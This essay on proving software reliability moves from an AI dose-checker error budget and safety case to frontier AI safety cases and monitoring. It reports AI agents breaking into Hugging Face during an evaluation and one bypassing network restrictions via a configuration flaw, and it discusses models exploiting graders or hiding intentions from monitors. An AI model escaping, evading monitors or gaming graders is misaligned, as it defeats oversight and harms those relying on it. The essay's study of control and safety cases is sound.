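Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculate how much testing the strictest targets would need. If a flight control system's probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be no more than 10⁻⁹, a system that just meets this target would run for about 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

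Reliability growth models are meant to shorten the wait by extrapolating from earlier repairs. Butler and Finelli apply one to a program that failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear, and nobody could be sure the trend would continue that far.

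They allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. A dose checker may qualify. If a hospital checks 100 doses an hour and wants fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the program may fail on at most one dose in 10¹¹. Demonstrating this takes 3 × 10¹¹ successful tests. At one millisecond each, 1,000 processors could run them in three and a half days.

However, someone would have to supply 300 billion realistic patients and the right verdict for each. A second program could calculate the verdicts, but it might make some of the same mistakes as the first. The tests would also supply each patient's weight as a number, so they would not check the scale.

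Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either lower their reliability targets or give up trying to prove by experiment that software meets them. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly finds that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified. DO-178C gives no guidance on reliability models based on development data because the available ones were not trusted.

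### An error budget for the dose checker

A dose checker may have failure rates high enough to measure. An error budget lists the ways the checker could accept an unsafe dose and adds their probabilities. All the figures in this example are invented.

Suppose one proposal in 100 is unsafe even though the weight and the table are correct, and the program accepts 5 per cent of these unsafe proposals. Suppose also that in one case in 10,000, a wrong weight misleads both the AI model and the program, and the program accepts an unsafe dose. A wrong table entry has the same effect in one case in 100,000.

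| Cause of the false acceptance | Probability per proposal | With a proposer ten times better |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe proposal that the program misses | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Wrong weight | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Wrong table entry | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

Making the proposer ten times better reduces the total by a factor of less than four. The scale then causes more than 60 per cent of the false acceptances, and even with a perfect proposer the total would still be 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

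Suppose the hospital buys a second scale, and comparing the two scales detects 95 per cent of the harmful weight errors. This reduces the total from 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ with the better proposer, but by only 16 per cent with the original one. The hospital should therefore improve the proposer or the program first, and buy the second scale once the weight is the main source of error.

At 100 proposals an hour, the original system accepts an unsafe dose about once every 16 hours, and the system with the better proposer does so about once every two and a half days. To meet SIL 1, a system would have to fail dangerously less than once in 11 years. The hospital would therefore need further protection, such as a pharmacist who reviews unusual doses.

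Adding the probabilities slightly overstates the total if two causes occur together, which is harmless. A more serious problem is the assumption that the program will still accept only 5 per cent of the better model's mistakes, since these may be harder to detect than the old ones. If 20 per cent pass, the total is 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. Training the model on the program's verdicts could further raise the share that passes.

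An average error rate also may not show which patients are at risk. A table error rate of one in 100,000 could mean that one rarely used drug has a wrong limit that endangers every patient who receives it. Finally, the budget omits processor faults, changes to a dose after approval and the harm from false rejections. If the program rejects 2 per cent of safe doses, about two patients an hour will wait for treatment they need.

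### From the budget to a safety case

A safety case combines such calculations with evidence and an argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The hospital might claim that, on one children's ward and with fixed versions of the model and the program, fewer than one proposal in 1,000 leads to an unsafe dose being accepted. The table gives invented evidence for this claim.

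| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of proposals are unsafe | Pharmacists found three unsafe doses in 1,000 representative proposals, which gives an upper bound of 0.8% | Fairly strong until someone updates the model |
| The program accepts at most 5% of unsafe proposals | It rejected all 60 unsafe doses in a trial | Weak, because staff invented the doses |
| A wrong weight causes a false acceptance in at most one case in 10,000 | The scale fails about once in 15 years and staff check it daily | Weak, because the check uses only one mass |
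| A wrong table entry does so in at most one case in 100,000 | Two pharmacists compared every entry with the manufacturers' limits | Fairly strong, unless the manufacturer was wrong |
| All other causes together are negligible | Engineers and nurses reviewed a list of possible failures | Weakest, because the list may be incomplete |

The hospital can strengthen the second claim by collecting 60 unsafe doses that the model actually proposed. If one proposal in 100 is unsafe, pharmacists would have to review about 6,000 to find them. To support the third claim, the hospital needs test masses across the whole range of patients' weights, and a way to detect errors that don't come from the scale, such as a nurse entering another child's weight.

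No number of trials can establish the last claim. Airbus's analysts made a similar claim when they concluded that no failure of a single data unit could defeat the A330's filter. The hospital can ask people outside the project to look for missing causes, and it can investigate every unexpected verdict in service, but it can't calculate how many causes are still missing.

Confidence also falls when the claims are combined. If the first four each hold with 95 per cent confidence, the confidence that all four hold may be as low as 80 per cent. The budget's total of 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ leaves some room below the claimed limit of one in 1,000, but two of its figures have weak support.

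### What AI developers and regulators ask for

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early proposal to use this method for the most capable AI models. It held that developers should be able to explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI turned to safety cases in 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

OpenAI began by tightening its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system in which classifiers examine a model's internal activity at every token it produces. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which review the model's actions and available reasoning. If an alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that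 the alarm is false. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

Pausing by default makes sense here because a paused training run mainly wastes time and money, whereas an unnecessary MCAS intervention could crash an aircraft. But false alarms can overwhelm the staff. If one action in 100,000 is a violation and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms for every violation.

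OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) stated that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called the safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

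Several of the guidelines reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* concern verifiers. They call for developers to review training data and adjust graders, the verifiers that reward a model during training, to penalise attempts to exploit them. Developers should not give graders access to the model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to hide its intentions from the monitor. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do and use live monitoring with high recall, which means that few harmful actions go undetected. The guidelines treat high recall as a goal and set no numerical limit for it like those in IEC 61508.

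IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should each be able to veto a run, and that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including its use as a grader. Similarly, a hospital that discovers a wrong table entry needs to be able to find every dose that relied on it.

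In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi says the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but doubts they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. thezvi also thinks they should count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Aviation records have a similar gap for false readings that computers discard. Recording blocked attempts would show how often safeguards have to stop a model, and so how much depends on them.

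By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases as a process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage, and uses several layers of protection so that it depends less on any one. OpenAI has its strongest models repeatedly try to escape from the training environment so that engineers can find weaknesses. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September an agent bypassed the network restrictions through a configuration flaw, and that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. A new control in the shared computing infrastructure can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of a command, without relying on each research job to shut itself down.

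Outside assessors will examine some of the evidence. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months testing four claims, including that training did not reward subversion and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo may publish its conclusions even if unfavourable, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence. The assessors also get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

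Regulators have set fewer technical requirements for monitors. California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, but neither sets a maximum error rate for a monitor. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company addresses both laws. In some cases it also covers models that are used only inside the company but might circumvent oversight. The EU's separate rules for high-risk systems, including many medical products, do not apply yet. They will require training and test data to be as free of errors as possible and systems to be resilient to faults.

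OpenAI has since proposed standards for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes the plan, which would require a developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to cross a capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor the model, a task OpenAI finds harder as models improve. The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is difficult to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI publishes because they come from its internal code.
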